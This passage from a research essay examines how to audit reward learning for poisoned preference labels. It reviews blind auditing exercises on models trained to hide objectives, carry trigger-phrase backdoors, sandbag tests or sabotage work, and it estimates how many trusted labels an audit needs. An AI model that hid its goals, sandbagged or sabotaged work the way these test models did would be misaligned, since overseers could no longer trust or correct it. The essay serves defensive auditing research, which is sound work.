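*PoisonBench* measures damage but not detection, because it had no defenders looking for the attack. The best-known exercise with defenders is Anthropic's, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The organisers taught a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, including, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), that they favour recipes containing chocolate. They gave the model the objective of exploiting these supposed flaws and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

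*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The paper also mentions a later exercise in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

The exercise is more relevant to auditing a finished model than to protecting a reward learner. An investigator can search for written descriptions of false beliefs, but a flipped label looks like an ordinary difference in taste. The success of three teams is therefore weak evidence that auditors with the same access would find a corrupted set of comparisons.

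A 2024 competition, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), came closer to that problem. The organisers trained five safety-tuned models on preference data, a quarter of which they had poisoned. Each model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The organisers knew the phrases, and the entrants had to find them. The organisers received 12 valid submissions, and one entrant recovered the phrase "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

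The two best entries compared the five models with one another to see which words' internal representations had changed most. They could do this because all five came from the same original model, but a real auditor is unlikely to have such a set of models. Under a rule described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), defenders could not use comparisons between the organisers' models as evidence, but they could compare a suspect model with a weaker one they knew to be harmless. A test of a reward learner could use the same rule, perhaps with an older reward model as the reference.

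The defenders also need to examine some clean systems, because auditors often find problems that nobody planted. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), auditors reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in about 25% of sessions, though the researchers had never taught the models that bias. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, ten sessions would have a 94% chance of producing at least one. The paper therefore measures detection by the share of independent sessions in which auditors identify the same preference.

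### Attackers who know the defence

Sheshadri and colleagues' results show how much a test's outcome can depend on the effort put into concealment. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviours in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. An automated investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

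Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had been trained more strongly not to confess, but it had also learned the behaviours differently, so concealment doesn't explain the whole gap. Several tools that helped on the easy group made results worse on the hard one, so a developer who tested only on easy models could choose the wrong tools.

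An attacker who corrupts preference data can adapt to a defence by flipping different labels or using more accounts. To test this, the defenders should settle on their methods first. The attackers then receive a copy of the defence, try attacks against it as often as their budget allows and submit the best one. The attacks should be new to the defenders, since defences can become tuned to the examples used to develop them. Reporting results separately for attackers who know the defence and those who don't would show how much it depends on secrecy.

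### Measuring the policy where the attack is

The developer then trains one policy on the original labels and another on the copy with planted labels, and compares their outputs. The difference shows how far the attack moved the policy, but not how much true reward was lost, which regret in a simulation does measure. The developer needs several runs of each kind to separate the attack's effect from ordinary variation between runs. The comparison should use the policy after optimisation, and should not rely on its overall win rate, which rose along with the bias in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

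An average over all prompts can also hide the attack. Suppose car-buying questions make up 1% of prompts, and the planted labels raise the share of car-buying answers that recommend one manufacturer from 20% to 60%. If no other answers mention the manufacturer, the share of all answers that recommend it rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. To detect this change 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, a test needs about 3,100 answers from each policy if the prompts are random, but only 16 if they are all about buying cars. *PoisonBench* shows a similar contrast. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models mentioned the chosen topic about as often as the clean copies did.

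*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on five versions of an internal model, three trained to sabotage work for Anthropic and two benign. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five correctly.

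The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores close to those of the benign models, and the agent didn't flag them in its summary reports, although some of their conversations contained clear sabotage. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. An evaluator of a reward learner could similarly read the outputs that changed most between the two policies.

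The saboteurs did not try to hide, so they were easier to catch than a careful attacker would be. Catching three out of three is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

### What trusted labels cost

When the developer plants the attack, it knows which labels are false. To look for a real attack, it needs trusted labels, for example from its own staff or from raters whose identity and work it has checked. In the simplest audit, trusted raters relabel randomly chosen pairs, and the developer counts how often they disagree with the original labels.

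Honest people disagree often, so the attack has to stand out against a high background rate. Suppose honest re-labelling contradicts the original 37% of the time, in line with the 63% agreement reported for HH-RLHF. If an attacker flips 1% of labels at random, honest raters contradict the flipped ones 63% of the time, and overall disagreement becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.37 + 0.01 \times 0.63 = 0.3726.$$

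Detecting a rise from 37% to 37.26%, with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, requires

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.37 \times 0.63} + 0.842\sqrt{0.3726 \times 0.6274}}{0.0026}\right)^2 \approx 213{,}000$$

re-labelled pairs. HH-RLHF has only 160,800, and re-labelling every one of them would detect the attack about 70% of the time. At two minutes per pair, 213,000 labels would take one person about four years of full-time work.

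If the auditor knows a slice in which the attacker flipped every label, disagreement there is 63% instead of 37%, and about 22 pairs are enough. That is less than an hour's work. Between these extremes, the number of labels depends on how much of the audited set the attacker flipped:

| Share of audited labels that are flipped | Disagreement | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.26% | 213,000 |
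| 10% | 39.6% | 2,150 |
| 50% | 50% | 88 |
| 100% | 63% | 22 |

If $s$ is the flipped share of the audited set, the requirement is roughly $21/s^2$. Auditing a set where $s$ is ten times higher reduces the requirement by a factor of 100.

The 213,000 figure also assumes that the auditor knows the honest disagreement rate exactly. If the auditor had to estimate it from a separate set of clean data, each of the two sets would need about 427,000 re-labelled pairs, and the comparison would work only if both sets were equally hard to judge. A slight change in prompts, instructions or raters could move honest disagreement by a quarter of a point, and more labels wouldn't distinguish such a change from an attack. Such a change is much less likely to explain the 26-point rise inside a fully flipped slice.

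### Finding the slice

An auditor could divide the data by subject and test each subject separately. With 100 subjects, the auditor would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. About 59 labels per subject, or 5,900 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a subject whose labels are all flipped. If the flipped pairs make up only a tenth of one subject, the same chance of detection would require about 5,900 labels per subject, or 590,000 in all. The auditor would also have to allow for subjects on which honest people disagree more than usual.

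Finding the affected slice of inputs can be hard even for someone who knows what the attack does. In a 2023 competition, entrants received the harmful outputs that a model would produce and had to find the planted triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that the best methods achieved a recall of about 0.16, and that sampling random sentences similar to the example prompts did about as well.

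A trained model's outputs sometimes reveal the slice of inputs on which its behaviour changes. One of the *AuditBench* behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. An investigator using ordinary conversation rarely found it. When a tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, some of the messages came from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another. This worked because the training data contained such users. The tool might also reveal a trigger phrase in poisoned prompts, but it probably wouldn't reveal which ordinary subject an attacker had chosen.

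Automated judges can help decide which pairs to re-label. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a reward model trained before and after HH-RLHF was added to its data. The later version still disagreed with 26% of the human labels, and a GPT-4 model often disagreed with the same ones. Re-labelling these pairs first is a reasonable way to find careless mistakes, but it would miss a successful attack, because a reward model that has learned the false labels agrees with them.

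To find labels that changed the reward model, an auditor should instead look at the pairs on which the earlier version disagreed with the label and the later version agrees. These made up another 26% of the dataset, and GPT-4 didn't support the human label in about a quarter of them, which leaves a shortlist of about 7% of the data. If an attacker had flipped a further 1% of the labels and all of these were on the shortlist, the flipped labels would make up about an eighth of it. However, honest disagreement on this shortlist would be well above 37%, so the auditor would have to look for subjects that stand out from the rest.

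### Combining a few trusted labels with many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for making a small number of trusted labels go further. In this audit, an LLM judge would first decide whether it disagrees with each original label in a large set of $N$ pairs. Trusted raters would then judge a random sample of $n$ pairs. Let $f$ be 1 when the LLM judge disagrees with the original label and $Y$ be 1 when the trusted rater does. The estimated disagreement rate is

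$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the LLM judge disagrees with 40% of all labels. On the random sample, it disagrees with 41% and the trusted raters disagree with 38%. The judge overestimates disagreement by 3 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 37%.

*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the idea to survey sampling in the 1970s and notes that the estimate is unbiased whatever predictor the evaluator uses, which is valuable when someone may have manipulated the judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from a judge's preference for its presentation. With prediction-powered inference, the trusted sample corrects for this preference on average, even if an attacker created it. The correction requires random sampling and a judge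 that the auditor chose without using the trusted labels.

Adding cheap labels from an LLM judge only modestly reduces the number of trusted labels the audit needs. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the number falls to about $1-\rho^2$ of the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the cheap and trusted labels. With a correlation of 0.5, the audit needs 160,000 trusted labels instead of 213,000. By their formulas for yes-or-no judgements, a judge that agrees with the trusted raters 75% of the time has a correlation of about 0.49. Even with 95% agreement, the audit would need about 43,000 trusted labels, and an LLM judge is unlikely to match one person's answers that closely when people often disagree with each other.

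Chen, Guo and Li also show that $1-\rho^2$ is a statistical limit for large samples, so a better way of combining the same labels would not avoid it. The saving depends on having many more labels from the judge than trusted ones. A poor judge can make the simple version of the estimate less precise than one based on trusted labels alone, according to *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024). The usual remedy is to give the judge's labels less weight when they predict the trusted ones badly.

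Prediction-powered inference may save more human judgements when an evaluator compares the trained policies. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) shows that the share saved in such a comparison is the squared correlation between the human and automatic measurements of the difference between two systems. An automatic check for one manufacturer's name could match human judgement almost perfectly. But the evaluator has to know which name to check for, so the method doesn't solve how to find the slice. Cheap labels can reduce the cost of an audit much more by suggesting where to look than by making an overall average more precise.

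### Attacks that nobody thought of

The main objection to planted attacks is that they cover only what the testers imagine. If the testers plant promotions of cars and politicians, good results are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who wants a chatbot to discourage people from joining unions. Researchers also keep finding biases in reward models that nobody had listed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and also had previously unreported biases toward the styles of particular models and toward certain answer orders.

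Planted behaviours may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues taught their models each behaviour through narrow extra training, which they warn can leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops more gradually. A few hundred planted labels could also be too easy to find if the organisers write them all in one afternoon, whereas a real attacker would submit them over months.

A developer can learn more from planted attacks than from seeing no sign of trouble, because planted attacks can measure how often defenders detect a stated class of attack. The class might be "up to 500 flipped labels on one consumer product, from at most ten accounts". The organisers can draw products, accounts and dates at random from that class instead of picking the ones they find interesting. If the defenders then detect ten attacks out of ten, the developer can be 95% confident that they would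 detect at least 74% of such attacks. To be equally confident of a detection rate of at least 95%, the developer would need them to detect 59 out of 59. These figures don't apply to attacks outside the class.

Defenders can find weaknesses that the organisers didn't plant. In Rando and colleagues' competition, one team found a phrase that made a model behave worse than the planted phrase did, although the two had no tokens in common. Organisers should therefore investigate unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms. They could also ask outsiders to design some of the attacks, which would widen the range of attacks tested but not cover every possible one.

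### What developers and institutes have reported

By October 2026, some parts of this design were in use, mainly for auditing finished models. Anthropic used automated auditing agents for the system cards (safety reports published with new models) of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of these agents found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. For their exercise, Treutlein and colleagues added blinding and benign controls to a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit.

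In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their alignment evaluations on each other's public models. Evaluators from another company are more independent, but their results don't show how many problems they miss unless someone has planted known problems in the models.

Research on preference poisoning covers other parts of the design. *PoisonBench* and Wu and colleagues specify their attackers' budgets and goals and measure the damage, but they use public datasets and open models, with no labelling company, account checks or staff who might notice something odd.

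No developer or public institute appears to have published a blind test in which it planted false preference labels in a production system and measured both whether they were detected and how they affected the policy. None appears to have reported how many trusted labels it collects for each subject, or how well its defences work against attackers who know how they work. Companies may run such tests privately, since publishing the results could help attackers.

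The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has proposed part of the missing work. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a section of its research agenda, suggests repeating the exercise by Marks and colleagues with deliberately corrupted reward models. One team would build the flaws into the models and another would try to find them. This would bring the exercise closer to reward learning, but it would not cover an attacker on a labelling platform, who can only submit labels. A test of that attack would have to start with the labels and follow them through the platform's checks, the reward model and the trained policy.
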